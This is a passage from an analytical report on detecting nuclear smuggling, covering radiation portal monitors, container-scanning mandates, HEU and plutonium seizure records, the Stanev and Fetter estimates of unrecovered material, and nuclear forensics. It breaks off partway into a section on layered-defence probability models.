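Later results showed that the new portals improved only a little on the old ones in primary inspection, and only when the nuclear material was lightly shielded, according to Biesecker's *New Radiation Portals Show Limited Gains, GAO Says*. They did better in secondary inspection, where they sometimes outperformed the handheld devices. The National Academy of Sciences and GAO both reviewed the programme and saw marginal improvements that did not justify the cost, according to Defense Daily's *Outside Reviewers See Few Positives in ASP Program*. The department cancelled the programme in 2011. Part of the problem was that heavy shielding or weak emission leaves a spectroscopic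 portal with little radiation to interpret, even though it interprets radiation better than the older portals.

The department next planned to buy commercially available monitors for the busiest ports, and it hoped that the upgraded fleet would eventually have 99 percent fewer nuisance alarms. By 2022 the replacements were more than three years late, and the versions under test had more nuisance alarms than the monitors already in use, according to GAO's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022). Customs officials told GAO that the extra alarms were partly due to specifications that included threats they considered improbable, HSToday reported. This is plausible, because each threat added to the list gives harmless cargo another way to set off an alarm. But the officials also had to deal with the alarms, so they had a reason to want a shorter list. The department later dropped the second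 phase of the purchase. Meanwhile, according to the officials, new software on the old monitors had cut nuisance alarms tenfold at one seaport.

The old monitors have lasted longer than expected. GAO found in 2016 that nearly 100 percent of the fleet was operational and could run until at least 2030 with proper maintenance. The inspector general objected in 2022 that this kind of figure measures availability, and an available monitor may still be unable to detect a threat. The panels degrade with age, and the monitors do not alert officers when a panel fails. A failing panel is easy to overlook because its main symptom is a lack of alarms, which is also what officers see when there is nothing to find. Customs and Border Protection requires officers to test the monitors, but some ports had left the tests out of their local procedures, and nobody had assessed the condition of the panels across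 the fleet since 2018. The agency ordered ports to add the tests in January 2021, during the audit.

### The mandate to scan every container

In 2007 Congress set a 2012 deadline for foreign ports to scan every container bound for the United States with both a radiation detector and an imaging machine before it was loaded. The department tried this at a handful of ports. In 2009 GAO reported that the department had scanned between 54 and 86 percent of US-bound containers at three fairly small ports but had not kept the rate above 5 percent at two larger ones. Scanning interrupts more traffic at large ports, and containers that change ships there may never pass a gate where a scanner could be installed.

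The European Union fiercely opposed the law, arguing that it would be costly and disruptive and would do little to improve security. The department extended the deadline in 2012, 2014, 2016 and apparently 2018. By 2019, twelve years after the law passed, ports were still not scanning everything. Henderson blamed limited foreign cooperation, unclear technical goals and shippers' reluctance to accept delays.

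Henderson then asked whether existing imaging machines could detect nuclear threats without flagging too much ordinary freight. He used 122,500 images of containers entering a European port by rail, about a fifth of which were empty, and modelled how nuclear devices, pieces of weapon material and lead shields would look in images from the same machine. A program searched each container image for continuous dense regions similar in size to the modelled objects. For a broad class of threats, including complete nuclear devices, at most about 2 percent of containers had a match. He considers about 3 percent the most that a port can set aside without disrupting trade.

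This is encouraging for imaging, since shielding material from the portal monitor makes it more visible to the scanner. Two percent of American traffic would be 1,000 containers a day. If the portal monitors flagged a different 1.5 percent of containers, the total would be 3.5 percent, slightly more than Henderson's limit. The images came from one port, whose mix of cargo may be unusual. The threats were simulated, so the study is better evidence of how often the system would raise false alarms than of how often it would catch a smuggler.

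Congress has since set a similar goal for the land borders. A 2021 law required a plan to scan all vehicles and freight trains entering by land by 2027, as GAO told Congress in January 2026. Customs and Border Protection bought 150 large scanners between 2020 and 2024 but had installed only 50, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Dinged on Port of Entry Inspections in OIG Report*. One reason was that the scanners interfere with the portal monitors, so two layers of detection at the same crossing made each other harder to use. The department tested a remedy at a factory in December 2025 and plans a trial at a large south-western crossing by the end of 2026. GAO reports that if the remedy works, installation should begin in 2028, a year after the date in the law.

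### Whether imperfect detectors deter

Radiation monitors can be useful even if they miss some loads. In its 2009 report, the Congressional Research Service argued that detectors can force a group into extra steps that expose it to other defences. For example, plotters who have to take a device apart to get it across the border must reassemble it inside the country, where the police may notice them. Detectors may also discourage a group from trying. The 2010 report identified failure as one of the few outcomes terrorists would find unacceptable, even if they do not fear punishment.

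Smugglers can also respond to monitors by changing routes. A remote crossing with poor roads and suspicious patrols would make the plot harder, but a small port without a detector may add only a few days to the journey, and the survey suggests that such ports are common. Researchers have built mathematical models of where to inspect when smugglers adapt in this way, but they have to make assumptions about how much the smugglers know and how they choose routes.

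Researchers have published hardly any direct evidence that detectors deter smuggling, whether testimony from plotters who were put off by them or a fall in attempts at newly equipped crossings compared with similar crossings without detectors. Border officers have seized highly enriched uranium in Bulgaria and Georgia, but those cases involved smugglers who were not deterred. An absence of seizures is also ambiguous, because there would be none whether detectors had deterred smugglers or nobody had tried to smuggle material across.

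Whether detectors deter a group also depends on what the group believes about them. A group that overestimates the monitors might abandon a plan that would have worked. But the monitors' weakness against shielded HEU has been public for years, and the groups most capable of building a bomb are probably also the most likely to have read about it.

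## Which layer caught the trafficked material that was seized

Police have made most of the known seizures of stolen nuclear material, though border detectors can register some of it. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2002), a report to the US Senate, lists 20 cases since 1992 involving HEU or plutonium and credits police investigations with 17 of them. Of the other three, customs officers made one seizure, a contamination test exposed one theft, and a border detector may have helped the police in the third case.

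The table below adds five cases from Zaitseva and Steinhäusler's *Nuclear Trafficking Issues in the Black Sea Region* (2014). The nuclear smuggling database that Zaitseva maintains at the University of Salzburg combines press reports with incidents that governments have confirmed to the IAEA. The paper's list ends in 2013, so the table leaves out any later seizures of HEU or plutonium.

| Date | Place | Material | How it came to light |
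|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Podolsk, Russia (Luch) | 1.5 kg HEU, 90% | Police |
| May 1993 | Lithuania | 0.1 kg HEU, 50% | Police |
| July 1993 | Murmansk area, Russia | 1.8 kg HEU, 36% | Police |
| Nov 1993 | Murmansk area, Russia | 4.5 kg HEU, 20% | Police |
| Mar 1994 | St Petersburg, Russia | 3.05 kg HEU, 90% | Police |
| May 1994 | Tengen, Germany | 6 g plutonium | Police |
| June 1994 | Landshut, Germany | 0.8 g HEU, 88% | Police |
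| July 1994 | Munich, Germany | 0.24 g plutonium | Police |
| Aug 1994 | Munich airport, Germany | 0.4 kg plutonium | Police |
| Dec 1994 | Prague, Czech Republic | 2.7 kg HEU, 88% | Police |
| June 1995 | Czech Republic | 0.4 g HEU, 88% | Police |
| June 1995 | Czech Republic | 17 g HEU, 88% | Police |
| June 1995 | Moscow, Russia (Elektrostal) | 1.7 kg HEU, 21% | Police |
| May 1999 | Rousse, Bulgaria | 4 g HEU | Customs |
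| Oct 1999 | Kara-Balta, Kyrgyzstan | 1.5 g plutonium | Police |
| Apr 2000 | Batumi, Georgia | 0.9 kg HEU, 30% | Possibly border detector and police |
| Sept 2000 | Tbilisi, Georgia | 0.4 g plutonium | Police |
| Dec 2000 | Germany | under 1 mg plutonium | Contamination test |
| Jan 2001 | Northern Greece | 3 g plutonium | Police |
| July 2001 | Paris, France | 5 g HEU, about 80% | Police |
| *Added:* 2000 | Elektrostal, Russia | 3.7 kg HEU, 21% | Unclear |
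| June 2003 | Sadakhlo, Georgia | 170 g HEU, 89% | Border detector, perhaps after a police warning |
| Early 2006 | Tbilisi, Georgia | 80 g HEU, 89% | Police |
| Mar 2010 | Tbilisi, Georgia | 18 g HEU, 89% | Police |
| June 2011 | Chisinau, Moldova | 4 g HEU | Police |

GAO lists the smaller Czech sample as 0.0004 grams, while Zaitseva and Steinhäusler list it as 0.415 grams. GAO probably confused grams with kilograms. The two lists also differ on the Bulgarian vial, which held 10 grams according to the Salzburg database.

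Leaving aside the unclear case, police caught the material in 20 of the 24 cases. The amounts were small. The HEU in GAO's 20 cases contained about 8.7 kilograms of uranium-235 in total, roughly a third of a significant quantity, and the plutonium came to about a twentieth of one.

### What GAO counts as police work

GAO's category of "police investigation" is broad. At Landshut and Munich, German police posed as buyers. In Prague, police acted on an anonymous tip. Lithuanian police investigating smuggled beryllium, an industrial metal, discovered that some of it was contaminated with HEU, apparently without the smugglers' knowledge. The police who caught the Luch thief suspected him of stealing equipment. In the Murmansk theft of July 1993, Russian security officers noticed that two fuel rods were missing and caught the thieves before the rods left the area. That success was at least partly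 due to the controls at the storage site, although one of the thieves was a guard there.

Customs officers in Bulgaria also found smuggled material without relying on a radiation detector. An officer at the Rousse crossing thought a driver fitted the profile of a smuggler, searched his papers and found a document describing uranium. The driver then offered a bribe, so officers searched the car thoroughly and found the vial in the boot, inside a lead container that might well have hidden its radiation from a detector.

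The police share also partly reflects where detectors were in use. Thirteen of GAO's 20 cases date from 1992 to 1995, before America's Second Line of Defense programme began in fiscal year 1997. By 2001 the programme had equipped eight sites, all in Russia. Police acted alone in seven of the 11 cases since 1999 where we know roughly who found the material. Detectors may have helped in two, Batumi and Sadakhlo, which accounted for about nine-tenths of the HEU in the 11 cases by weight. Both are doubtful, however. GAO's information on Batumi came partly from unconfirmed reports, and Zaitseva and Steinhäusler leave that case out of their list of highly credible incidents.

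A larger sample shows the same pattern as GAO's list. Zaitseva and Steinhäusler examined 130 cases around the Black Sea between 1991 and 2012 in which people tried to profit from nuclear or other radioactive material. Police and intelligence services intercepted 118, and border services 12. Border detectors in the region find radioactive cargo, but little of it is criminal. Customs posts in southern Russia and the North Caucasus stopped 7,311 radioactive loads in 2010, and officials treated 17 of them as offences. Most of the rest were naturally radioactive goods or contaminated scrap metal.

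Smugglers are most exposed when they look for a buyer, because they have to tell strangers what they have. They don't have to tell anyone at a border, and highly enriched uranium (HEU) is hard to detect there because it gives off little radiation.

### Munich, 1994

German police seized a quarter of a gram of plutonium in Munich on 25 July 1994. Two weeks later, undercover police who had posed as buyers intercepted a suitcase with about 363 grams at Munich airport, where it had arrived on a passenger flight from Moscow. Investigators believe the plutonium came from the Institute of Physics and Power Engineering, a Russian reactor research centre that holds several tons of weapons-usable material.

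A German court sentenced a Colombian to almost five years in prison and his Spanish accomplices to between three and four. Germany expelled them all after they served half their terms. By February 1996, according to GAO, Russian authorities had arrested several accomplices, including a key figure in the theft. The sting led investigators to the people who took the material, which a detector alarm at the airport might not have done.

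It also caused a scandal, because smugglers had carried plutonium on an ordinary Lufthansa flight for a fictitious buyer. Critics could reasonably ask whether anyone would have brought it to Germany without the police offer. The arrests do not answer that question, because the thieves might have taken the plutonium anyway and offered it to someone else.

Germany then stopped running such stings. Zaitseva and Steinhäusler connect this with a fall of about half in the incidents their database recorded in 1996 and 1997. If they are right, the stings may have created some of the trade, or they may have exposed sales that continued undetected after the stings ended. Russia was also improving security at its nuclear sites in those years, which could have reduced the supply.

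### Sadakhlo, 2003

On 26 June 2003, an Armenian named Garik Dadayan walked across the border into Georgia with about 170 grams of unshielded HEU in a tea box. A US-supplied detector sounded an alarm, and the Georgians arrested him. This would be the clearest success for border detectors in the table, but the alarm may not have been the only reason he was caught. In *100 Grams (and Counting…)* (2008), the journalist Michael Bronner cites researchers familiar with the case who said that Georgian agents had followed Dadayan for hours and may have warned the border post. Zaitseva and Steinhäusler also say it is unclear whether the guards knew he was coming.

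A warning could have ensured that the detector was on and that someone was watching it, which was not guaranteed in Georgia. John Trumble, who had run an American border assistance programme there, told Bronner that power could fail ten or more times a day. The monitors needed restarting each time, and some guards grew tired of walking 100 metres to do it. The Sadakhlo case therefore shows that a working detector can register unshielded HEU, but it does not show that the detector there would have caught Dadayan on an ordinary day.

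### Tbilisi, 2006

Georgian intelligence first heard of Oleg Khintsagov, a small-time Russian trader, in January 2005. Informants in South Ossetia, a breakaway region outside the Georgian government's control, reported that he was offering radioactive material. Investigators asked for a sample and got one about a year later. It weighed 2.5 grams and was almost 90 percent uranium-235, although a Georgian laboratory at first measured 37 percent. Khintsagov and three Georgian partners asked $1 million for 100 grams and promised another two or three kilograms if the sale went well. Their customer was an undercover agent who spoke Turkish and claimed to represent "a very serious organization".

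Khintsagov carried the uranium into Georgia on 31 January 2006 in plastic bags, apparently without shielding. The United States had paid for radiation monitors on both sides of the crossing, but they did not stop him. Zaitseva and Steinhäusler attribute this to the weak radiation from HEU. Georgian border guards told Bronner that their monitors were often broken or switched off. Bronner also obtained a document, which Georgian officials identified as a Russian intelligence report, alleging that Khintsagov's cousin, a former customs officer, had used his connections to get them across unchecked. If that is true, a more sensitive detector would have made no difference, because the same favour would have got them past both the detector and the officers who were supposed to respond to it.

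The sting almost failed the next day. The police came to the meeting at a Tbilisi market without cash, and the smugglers refused to hand over the uranium first. At a second meeting, two of the smugglers got scared and disappeared into the crowd. Khintsagov and the uranium were already gone, and for several hours the police did not know where either was. Then his partner phoned home to say he was staying with a relative, and gave the number. The police, who were listening, traced it to a flat and found the bags in Khintsagov's briefcase.

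In a preface to Bronner's report, Matthew Bunn concludes that police work succeeded where radiation detection failed, and he argues for more international police cooperation, including stings. The comparison slightly favors the police, because they had helped to arrange the crossing. In Zaitseva and Steinhäusler's account, Khintsagov offered to sell the sample in Russia, and the agent insisted on Tbilisi. Bronner's sources said the smugglers wanted to meet in South Ossetia and the agent proposed the market. In both versions, the smugglers brought the uranium to Tbilisi because their supposed customer wanted it there.

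### Chisinau, 2011, and the Georgian arrests of 2026

Police in Chisinau, the capital of Moldova, seized 4 grams of HEU on 27 June 2011. Press accounts describe another sting, in which the sellers delivered a sample to a man working with the police and reportedly offered kilograms more. Officers arrested the go-between, but the suspected supplier escaped. Zaitseva and Steinhäusler suspect a link to the vial seized in Bulgaria in 1999 and the HEU that French police found in Paris in 2001. If all three seizures came from one source, that source could still supply samples a decade later, despite two rounds of arrests.

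Similarly, after two years in prison for the Sadakhlo case, Dadayan supplied the HEU that police seized in Tbilisi, Georgia, in 2010. Arresting a courier removes one sample from the market but often leaves the person or the stock behind it untouched.

Many cases do not involve weapons-usable material. Georgia's security service announced on 7 October 2026 that it had arrested a Georgian who wanted $700,000 from a foreign buyer for some uranium-238, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Georgia arrests man for attempting sale of uranium-238 to foreign national*. Uranium-238 is not fissile, so the arrest does not belong in the table. The seller may have thought he had weapons-usable material, or hoped a buyer would believe he did.

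In February 2026 Georgia detained two people who had tried to buy uranium for $3 million, along with an unnamed radioactive isotope. The uranium's enrichment is not public, so there is no basis for calling it bomb material. The case is unusual because the suspects were buyers, while most of the groups that Zaitseva and Steinhäusler studied were sellers looking for a buyer.

### What the IAEA database contains

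Governments report cases like these to the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, along with many unrelated to bombs. The agency classes 359 of the 4,626 incidents up to 2025 as known or probable trafficking or malicious use. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that 14 percent of all incidents, or about 650, involved nuclear material, which includes natural and depleted uranium as well as HEU and plutonium. Another 60 percent involved other radioactive material, and the rest involved contaminated or other goods.

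The trafficking group included only six of the 168 incidents reported for 2023, according to IAEA (2024), and three of the 147 reported for 2024, according to IAEA (2025). Most traffickers act on impulse, with little planning or technical skill, according to Physics Today, although a few cases in the past decade looked better organised. Some sellers pass off ordinary material as radioactive. The plutonium found at Tengen, which is on GAO's list, may have been part of a fraud. It was mixed with mercury, broken glass and brush bristles, and GAO suspects a connection with "red mercury", a supposed nuclear ingredient that swindlers sold in those years.

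The thefts behind the IAEA's warnings about transport matter for public safety and the risk of dirty bombs, but they are poor evidence about the security of HEU. The IAEA's database holds 730 thefts and attempted thefts, about 400 of them during authorised transport, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that the material was not recovered in more than 59 percent of the transport cases. Most of the stolen or lost items were radioactive sources from industry or medicine. Nuclear News explains that thieves may take the devices for resale or scrap, and that some may not know or care that the devices are radioactive. According to JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, all 20 thefts reported for 2024 involved radioactive sources, 18 of them industrial sources in the two least dangerous categories.

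Most seizures of potentially weapons-usable material have involved grams, and the IAEA dates the last one involving kilograms to 1994. That date seems to conflict with the 1.7 kilograms of HEU from Elektrostal that police seized in Moscow in June 1995. The Salzburg list marks the 1995 case as confirmed to the IAEA, so the agency knew about it. The agency may be counting uranium-235 instead of total weight, which would make 1994 correct, because the 1995 material contained only about 0.36 kilograms of uranium-235 and the material seized in Prague in December 1994 contained about 2.4. This is a guess, and the agency may have left the 1995 case out. By total weight, the last known kilogram-scale seizure was of 3.7 kilograms at Elektrostal in 2000, which Russia never confirmed to the IAEA.

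### Open-source collections

Outsiders cannot easily check the IAEA's entries, because only participating governments and a few international organisations have access to them, so researchers have built their own collections. The Salzburg collection had more than 3,000 cases by 2014. For 1993 to 1999 it contained about 300 incidents that governments had not confirmed to the IAEA, which almost doubled the total. The number of incidents in the two sets still rose and fell at similar times.

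The recorded amount of stolen HEU depends heavily on the database used. The Salzburg list for 1992 to 2013 totals about 19.6 kilograms of HEU and plutonium. Four unconfirmed Russian cases account for 11.5 kilograms of that, or 59 percent. Counting only confirmed cases would leave out more than half the material, including what the Luch thief took.

The James Martin Center in Monterey, California, compiled another open-source collection for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, covering the former Soviet Union. Zaitseva and Steinhäusler took the Russian customs figures and some details of the Bulgarian seizure from it. The collection is useful for such details, which an official count leaves out. But open-source researchers depend on what journalists and officials choose to publish, and early press reports of "weapons-grade" uranium are often wrong. The collections also share sources, so agreement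 between them is weaker confirmation than it looks.

Even the official counts depend on how a case is defined. GAO reported that the IAEA had confirmed 17 trafficking cases involving HEU or plutonium by the end of 2001. Zaitseva and Steinhäusler gave 15 for a period ending in 2012, because they counted only unauthorised possession and excluded finds in scrap yards. Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* gives 12 cases of "enriched uranium" and two of plutonium. These totals suggest few new confirmed cases between 2012 and 2019, but the changing categories make that uncertain.

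### Biases in the seizure record

Stings affect both the number of cases and the kind of smuggler caught, favouring those who have no buyer. The Luch thief had no buyer in mind when he took the uranium. The naval officers who stole fuel near Murmansk in November 1993 kept it in a garage for months while they looked for a customer, and the Prague gang hid its material for about half a year. Smugglers looking for a buyer are relatively easy to catch, because the police can pose as one. A thief working to order for a terrorist group would not need to look for a buyer.

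An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose smugglers move 100 loads, 80 without a buyer and 20 with one waiting. Border detectors catch a tenth of each kind, which is eight without a buyer and two with one. Police then catch half of the remaining 72 loads without a buyer, or 36, but only one of the 18 with a buyer. Police make 37 of the 47 seizures, or 79 percent, close to their share in the table, even though they stop only one load that has a buyer and detectors stop two. Each layer's share of seizures therefore doesn't show which layer would be more useful against the plot that governments fear most.

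Police might equally do better than this against a planned purchase, since a terrorist group may itself be under surveillance. The seizure record has too few such cases to tell. GAO found no sign that its 20 incidents were part of organised crime or terrorism. Zaitseva and Steinhäusler are more cautious, because the most professional smugglers are the least likely to appear in the data. They found that about a quarter of some 330 incidents around the Black Sea outside Russia involved three or more people, which is enough to meet the United Nations' loose definition of an organised criminal group.

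Reporting also distorts the record. Governments report incidents to the IAEA voluntarily, and only 34 of the 145 participating states reported any for 2025. The total rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025, but the IAEA attributes the increase to late reports of older incidents. A peak in 2006 came mainly from a temporary change in how one country reported. GAO's officials thought the true number of HEU and plutonium cases was probably higher than the known number, because governments may keep quiet to protect an investigation or avoid embarrassment.

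Successful smuggling does not appear in any of these databases unless someone later finds the material, so the IAEA does not know how many sales have gone through.

People who decide against smuggling do not appear in the record either, and both detectors and stings may discourage them. Georgian intelligence officers who studied smuggling patterns with the CIA concluded that sellers drop hints to several criminal contacts, watch where the information spreads, and then offer a gram or two to test whether the buyer is genuine. This can take years, probably partly because sellers fear undercover police, and the delay gives informants more time to hear about the material.

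## Estimates of stolen material that was never recovered

Nobody knows what share of stolen nuclear material the authorities seize, so researchers cannot calculate how much is still missing. Plant accounts cannot provide the figure either, because their errors are far larger than any known theft. American records, for example, are about 2,400 kilograms of plutonium short, but there is no evidence that any of it was stolen. In *Estimating the Amount of Nuclear Weapon-usable Material Outside Government Control*, Stanev and Fetter (2017) tried to infer the missing amount from seizures. They concluded that 90 to 250 kilograms of HEU and plutonium remained outside government control, which they said was enough for up to ten nuclear weapons. They had found no earlier published attempt at such an estimate and called their own preliminary.

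Their data are 21 seizures between 1992 and 2015, totaling 19.72 kilograms and mostly listed in the table above. The seizures come from the Salzburg database, which certainly has gaps. In 1999 a Russian official said that his ministry's plants had recorded 52 diversions of nuclear material of all kinds from 1992 to 1995, but the database has only 21 Russian thefts for those years, according to Zaitseva and Steinhäusler.

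### How the capture rate changes the answer

Let *c* be the share of stolen material, by weight, that the authorities seize. If they have seized 20 kilograms, then:

missing material = 20 × (1 − *c*) / *c*

At a capture rate of 20 percent, 80 kilograms are missing. The missing amount more than doubles to 180 kilograms if the rate is 10 percent, and falls to 30 kilograms if it is 40 percent.

The amount missing also depends on the size of the thefts. Suppose police catch one parcel in five and have seized 20 parcels of 1 kilogram each. The 80 parcels they missed total 80 kilograms if each also weighs 1 kilogram, but 138 kilograms if two of them are 30-kilogram caches. The seizures could be the same in either case, because police who catch one parcel in five would miss both caches 64 percent of the time (0.8²).

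Alternatively, the police might have caught every small thief but missed three caches of 25 kilograms each. They would have seized 87 percent of the parcels but only 21 percent of the material. The missing 75 kilograms would be about the same amount as in 80 small parcels, but a bomb-maker would need to find far fewer sellers.

### Four ways to estimate the missing amount

Stanev and Fetter began by treating every capture rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. The chance that less than *X* kilograms is missing is then *X* / (*X* + 20), which gives a 50 percent chance of less than 20 kilograms and a 75 percent chance of less than 60. They also give a 90 percent chance of less than 120 kilograms, but this seems to be a slip, since their formula gives 86 percent for that amount and reaches 90 percent only at 180 kilograms.

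They then used capture rates from other black markets. They calculated that American authorities seized 6 to 16 percent of heroin and 24 to 43 percent of cocaine between 2000 and 2010. Estimates for African ivory run from 4 to 19 percent, and for stolen art from 6 to 20 percent. Assuming that the capture rate for nuclear material is in the same broad range, they estimated a 50 percent chance that less than 65 to 95 kilograms was missing.

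This comparison could mislead in either direction. Nuclear smugglers looking for a buyer are probably easier to catch than drug couriers, but those who already have a buyer may be harder to catch.

Another method uses the variation in seizures from year to year. If smugglers make the same number of attempts every year and police stop each attempt with probability *q* (the capture rate), the variance of the yearly seizures equals their mean multiplied by (1 − *q*). There were too few seizures of HEU and plutonium to use, so Stanev and Fetter used seizures of all radioactive material around the Black Sea. These averaged 6.0 a year with a variance of 8.1, which would make *q* negative. Leaving out 1994, an unusually busy year, gave a capture rate of 24 percent. They then restored 1994, grouped the years in pairs and corrected for the excess variance, which gave about 15 percent.

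This result deserves little weight. The number of attempts surely changes from year to year, and if it follows a Poisson distribution, the variance of the seizures equals their mean whatever share the police catch. Stanev and Fetter concede in a note that a more realistic model of this kind would invalidate their formula. They also calculated their correction from the same variance it was supposed to correct, so combining the formulas as printed cancels out the variance and gives a capture rate of zero. The 15 percent presumably comes from details of the calculation, such as how they grouped the years.

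Stanev and Fetter's last method is one that biologists use to estimate animal populations. Biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. If few do, the population is probably large. Because seized uranium isn't released, Stanev and Fetter counted two seizures from the same source as a recapture. With 21 seizures and one such link, they estimated a total of about 105 parcels. At the average weight of the seized parcels, the 84 missing ones would weigh about 80 kilograms.

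The estimate of 105 parcels had a standard deviation of about 70, and small changes in method change it a lot. The formula printed in the paper gives about 189 parcels, or nearly 160 kilograms missing, but the figure of 105 comes from a common variant that adds one to the number of links. With three links instead of one, the same variant would give about 54 parcels and some 30 kilograms missing. Three may be closer to the truth, since investigators have reported a connected series of seizures in Georgia, another in Bulgaria, France and Moldova, and a third in Germany and the Czech Republic.

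### The correction for large caches

Together these methods gave 40 to 110 kilograms, with a best estimate of 80. The final figure is higher because it also allows for parcels larger than any police had seized.

The seized parcels averaged 0.95 kilograms, and none weighed more than 5. To estimate what share of the missing parcels might weigh more than that, Stanev and Fetter sorted the seizures into 1-kilogram classes and applied a rule developed by Alan Turing and Irving Good. Under this rule, the chance that the next observation falls in a new class equals the share of existing observations that are the only one in their class. Two of the 21 seizures, 4.5 kilograms from the Murmansk area and 3.7 kilograms from Elektrostal, were the only ones in their classes, so the rule implies that about 9.5 percent of parcels weigh more than 5 kilograms. A curve of parcel weights that allows for this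 has an average of 2.13 kilograms, which raises the best estimate to 180 kilograms and the range to 90 to 250.

More than half of the best estimate depends on two Russian cases that Russia never confirmed to the IAEA. In 1998 the Russian security services reported catching employees of a nuclear facility in Chelyabinsk province who were trying to divert 18.5 kilograms of HEU. Including that case would raise the estimate further, to a range of 100 to 430 kilograms.

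The figure of ten weapons comes from dividing 250 kilograms by 25 kilograms, the IAEA's significant quantity. But the IAEA counts only uranium-235, which made up about half the weight of the seized HEU. If the missing material is similar, 90 to 250 kilograms would be about two to five significant quantities, scattered among an unknown number of holders.

Counting only known thefts gives a much smaller amount. *Tracking nuclear material worldwide* describes an early version of Zaitseva's database, then at Stanford University, which recorded about 40 kilograms stolen in the former Soviet Union over a decade. The authorities had recovered most of it, but 2 kilograms of HEU from a research reactor in Georgia were still missing. Zaitseva called the known cases "the tip of the iceberg". She may be right, but the difference between a few kilograms and 250 is entirely inferred.

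### What a laboratory can learn from a sample

Nuclear forensics, the laboratory study of seized material, can connect seizures to each other and sometimes to a source. Smith's *Chemical and Isotopic Signatures for Transboundary Nuclear Source and Route Attribution* describes Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's analysis of the vial from Bulgaria. It contained 4 grams of fine black uranium oxide, in which 72.66 percent of the uranium atoms were uranium-235 and 12.13 percent were uranium-236. Uranium-236 is almost absent in nature and forms when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron without splitting, so the uranium must have been in a reactor. Residual plutonium and radioactive caesium were further evidence of this, and chemical impurities indicated that a plant had then reprocessed the fuel.

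The packaging gave weaker clues. The yellow wax around the vial contained a pigment that manufacturers rarely use in North America, the paper label contained wood fibres from non-American species, and the lead of the container did not match American ores. These clues are decent evidence against an American origin, but they do not rule out most other countries.

Laboratories can also date uranium by its decay products, as they did with North Korea's plutonium. The Livermore team dated the Bulgarian sample to 30 October 1993, give or take a month, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2015), an American investigative news organisation.

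To identify the plant, a laboratory has to compare the sample with material or records from candidate plants. Livermore uses a classified library for this. American officials told the Center for Public Integrity that the isotopes and other evidence pointed to Mayak, a Russian complex in the Urals. Livermore also paid a Russian institute $50,000 to analyse half a gram independently. The Russian scientists confirmed the measurements, including the sign of reprocessing, but said any nuclear state with suitable facilities could have made the uranium.

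### Bulgaria, France and Moldova

The HEU seized in Paris in 2001 closely resembled the Bulgarian sample. Its reported enrichment was 72.57 percent, compared with 72.65 percent for the Bulgarian sample in the same list, and the lead containers looked alike. Patrick Grant, one of Livermore's lead investigators, said the two results "correlate very well". He would not discuss the Chisinau sample, but Moldovan authorities said a preliminary Livermore report had found it very similar too, and American officials speaking anonymously agreed. The Chisinau sample's link to the other two is therefore less well documented, though all three cases had a Moldovan connection, which supports the link.

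Three unrelated thefts would probably not produce such a match. A single theft in the 1990s fits the evidence better, because the uranium dates from 1993, when security at Russian plants was very weak, and someone still had some of it in 2011. Five current or former American officials told the Center for Public Integrity that intelligence agencies agreed thieves might have taken enough for a bomb. The sellers encouraged that view. The man arrested in Paris was offering 30 kilograms, and a senior Moldovan investigator said the Chisinau group had planned to deliver 10.

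Police have seized less than 20 grams in the three cases combined, and the missing kilograms may never have existed. Grant and colleagues wrote in a 2014 textbook that the Bulgarian vial resembled those in which Russian plants keep samples of particular production runs. A plant might have dozens of these vials. Matthew Bunn told the Center for Public Integrity that a thief could easily sweep a roomful of such samples into a suitcase. The thief would then have a few dozen grams of genuine HEU, from the same batch and in the same packaging, and could sell it vial by vial for years.

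The match therefore cannot show whether the thief had kilograms or only a handful of vials, since we would expect identical samples in either case. The packaging is slight evidence for the handful, because a thief with loose powder would also have needed to obtain matching vials. If the uranium did come from Mayak, the plant's records might show whether the rest of the batch was ever missing. Russia has not said whether it investigated the Moldovan case.

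### Sellers who exaggerate

Sellers have a reason to claim a large stock, since a few grams are useless to a bomb-maker. In April 2003 Ukrainian police arrested two groups near Odessa who were offering radioactive caesium and strontium as weapon-grade plutonium. Zaitseva and Steinhäusler report that the groups had promised 40 more such sources. The claims in Moldova were inconsistent. The country's supreme court found that the group's leader had meant to sell 1 kilogram, a tenth of the amount the police investigator described.

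Scepticism about smuggling cases can also be excessive. Laboratory tests showed that the material in the Chisinau case was HEU, and the IAEA describes it as such. According to The Daily Beast's *Uranium Smuggling Arrests in Moldova Revive Security Debate* (2011), a spokesman for Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, dismissed the story after the arrests as "grandmother's fairy tales", arguing that the asking price of €20 million was far too low for real HEU.

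Some seized samples come from larger stocks. In June 1994 German police seized less than a gram of HEU at Landshut, and six months later Czech police found 2.7 kilograms of the same enrichment in Prague. Two more small samples surfaced in the Czech Republic in 1995, and Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* links their composition to both earlier seizures. The IAEA (2019) also reported "indications" that some seized material came from larger unsecured stockpiles, but did not say how large.

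A sample is thus a reason to search for a cache, but the seller's figure is almost worthless as an estimate of its size.

### Why better locks cannot contain it

Locks, guards and the removal of HEU from weak sites can prevent future thefts, but they have no effect on uranium that left a plant in 1993, which will not decay to a harmless level in any useful time. Some of it may be lost or buried, or its holder may have died without telling anyone. Only people working outside the plant, such as police, intelligence officers and border guards, can find what is still for sale, so they would be needed even if every store were perfectly secure.

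The seizures on Stanev and Fetter's list from 2001 to 2015 total about 270 grams, and at that pace it would take more than 4,000 years to collect 80 kilograms. Investigators therefore need to trace a sample back to its owner, or stop the one shipment large enough for a bomb. By 2015, seven people had been prosecuted over the three matching samples, and officials regarded all seven as low-level members of the ring. Moldova asked Russia several times for information about the suspected leader in the Chisinau case, who had reportedly fled there, but got no answer.

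## Mathematical models of layered defence

Analysts estimate how likely a nuclear attack is by assigning a probability to each stage of a plot and combining the probabilities in a mathematical model. They would need to do this even if they knew exactly how much material was missing. Their estimates differ enormously, but the models can still help find weak layers.

### Multiplying the layers

Suppose three layers each stop 70 percent of attempts and fail independently. Their chances of failure multiply, as with the alarm sensors at a plant, so 0.3³, or 2.7 percent, of attempts get past all three. Most models of layered defence start from this product rule.

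Now suppose that in one attempt out of ten, the smugglers bribe an official who can disable two of the layers. Only the third layer is left, so 30 percent of those attempts succeed. The overall share that gets through is:

0.9 × 0.027 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.054

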